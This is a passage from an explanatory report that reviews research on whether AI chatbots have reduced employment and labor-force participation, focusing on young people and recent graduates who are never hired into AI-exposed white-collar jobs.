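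*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer support, to official data on pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, their earnings and recorded hours had not measurably changed, and the estimates ruled out effects of more than 2 percent.

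This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly harm people who already had these jobs, and the ADP records show the same for experienced workers. It is weaker evidence about young people looking for a first job. The surveys also ended in 2024, so they do not measure the effects of later, much more capable AI.

Other comparisons have also found little effect from AI. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) used the household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations than among others. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did after commercial computers spread from 1984 and the commercial internet from 1996.

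Company announcements are poor evidence that AI is causing layoffs. According to the Brookings review, chief executives who overhired during the pandemic have an incentive to blame AI for later layoffs.

### Young people who are never hired

Suppose a software firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires four. Of the six it no longer hires, three take jobs in shops or hospitals and count as employed. One keeps looking for programming work and counts as unemployed. One goes to graduate school and another stops looking for work, so both count as nonparticipants. None of the six is a displaced worker, because none has lost a job.

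Surveys of displaced workers would miss all six. Comparisons of unemployment by occupation would probably miss them too, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. If the graduate who is still searching once worked in a coffee shop, the survey counts him as an unemployed barista. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result is therefore weak evidence about people who have never worked in an exposed job.

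In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco followed individuals in the household survey from month to month and divided occupations into three groups by exposure to AI. The share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025.

Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs declined mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the labor force into those jobs. Among young people entering the labor force, the share who found an exposed job in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Atkinson and Yamco found no similar pattern in past business cycles. Layoffs did not cause the decline, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Unemployed people in that group also did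 not take longer than others to find work.

In a later study that combined the household survey with data on job openings, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that rates of finding jobs and switching employers had also fallen more for workers in exposed occupations than for others. People in exposed jobs may therefore be staying in them because they see fewer alternatives.

These studies show that young people have a harder time getting in, but most of those affected are still looking for work. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) gives the changes between April 2023, when the job market was strongest, and December 2025:

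| | Employment-to-population ratio | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 24 | −2.24 points | +3.51 | −0.35 |
| Ages 25 to 64 | +0.15 | +0.63 | +0.68 |
| Recent college graduates | −3.23 | +1.98 | −1.58 |

Lower participation accounts for about a seventh of the fall in employment among people aged 18 to 24, and higher unemployment accounts for the rest. Among recent graduates, lower participation accounts for about half of the fall, which makes them the clearest case of young people in the United States leaving the labor force or not entering it.

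It is not clear that AI caused the fall in graduates' participation. Rodgers and Kassens related young people's outcomes in each state to the numbers of job openings and of openings that asked for AI skills. The drop in ordinary job openings was the largest factor, and predicted a fall of 0.82 points in graduates' participation. Growth in AI-related openings accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in employment among people aged 18 to 24, but predicted a rise of 0.70 points in graduates' participation. However, these openings show where employers want people with AI skills, not where AI has replaced people.

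Whether these losses last depends on what the graduates do next. Those who go to graduate school will probably look for work in a few years, perhaps with better prospects. Those who stay home are at more risk of remaining out of the labor force. Because they have never had a job, they usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, which kept many of Valletta's job losers searching, and they cannot get disability insurance. Those whose parents can support them may not need either.

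People may also stop trying because they expect AI to take the jobs they would have trained for. Remy Levin, an economist at the University of Connecticut, says in Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force* (2026) that young men who read online that there will be no jobs may see little point in preparing for one. Participation could then fall before AI is able to do the work, although Levin gives no estimate of how many men think this way.

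If AI kept some young people from ever entering the labor force, the fall in participation would be hard to see at first. Roughly 4 million Americans turn 22 each year. If 5 percent of them never entered because of AI, participation would fall by about 0.07 points a year, a third of the effect of aging. The loss would be about 0.7 points after ten years and nearly 3 after forty. Economists call this gradual change, driven by who enters and who retires, cohort replacement. Young women who might have become telephone operators in the 1920s found other work instead, and most young Americans seem to be doing the same so far.

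### The missing white-collar jobs

A larger estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. They wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

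One analysis extended the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to 2026, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The same analysis found that the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

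The gap of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. If it would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly from 2019 to 2026, there would be no gap. The labor force is growing more slowly than it did before the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

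Even if AI caused all the white-collar job losses, most of the 1.5 million people who would have held those jobs are probably still in the labor force. If all of them had left it, participation would be about 0.5 percentage points lower. Participation among people aged 25 to 64 rose over most of the period when white-collar jobs were disappearing, which suggests that many of these people work elsewhere.

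### How large an effect the data could hide

The payroll records give a rough upper limit on how many people AI could have pushed out of work by June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew about 2 percent less than employment as a whole. A fifth of American workers is about 33 million people, so the shortfall is about 650,000 jobs. If AI caused all of it and everyone affected left the labor force, the participation rate would be about 0.24 percentage points lower.

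The limit is rough because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and have more exposed jobs. It would also be too low if AI had reduced employment in less exposed jobs, for example because laid-off programmers spent less in local shops. But several of its assumptions push it up, since many people who miss out on an exposed job take another one. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that the decline among young people alone could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, or about 170,000 people. If all of them had stopped looking for work instead, the participation rate would have fallen by 0.06 points.

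An AI effect of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points could easily go unnoticed in the national participation rate. Economists estimate that aging alone lowers the rate by about 0.2 to 0.25 points a year, so over four years their estimates differ by as much as 0.2 points. Sanzenbacher's estimate for older workers, about 0.1 points a year if the effect is real, would also be hard to see. So would the 0.3-point loss expected if AI displaced 6.5 percent of workers and 8 percent of them left the labor force, although payroll records would probably show the layoffs.

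The data make a much larger effect unlikely. On the bureau's adjusted series, which spreads the January correction over earlier years, lower participation reduced the employment-to-population ratio by only 0.48 points between January 2023 and July 2026, according to Poleg. Aging alone should have lowered participation by 0.7 to 0.9 points in that time, and July was the lowest month of the year. If AI had already driven 2.8 million people, or one point of participation, out of the labor force, more than 2.8 million others would have had to join to keep the decline this small.
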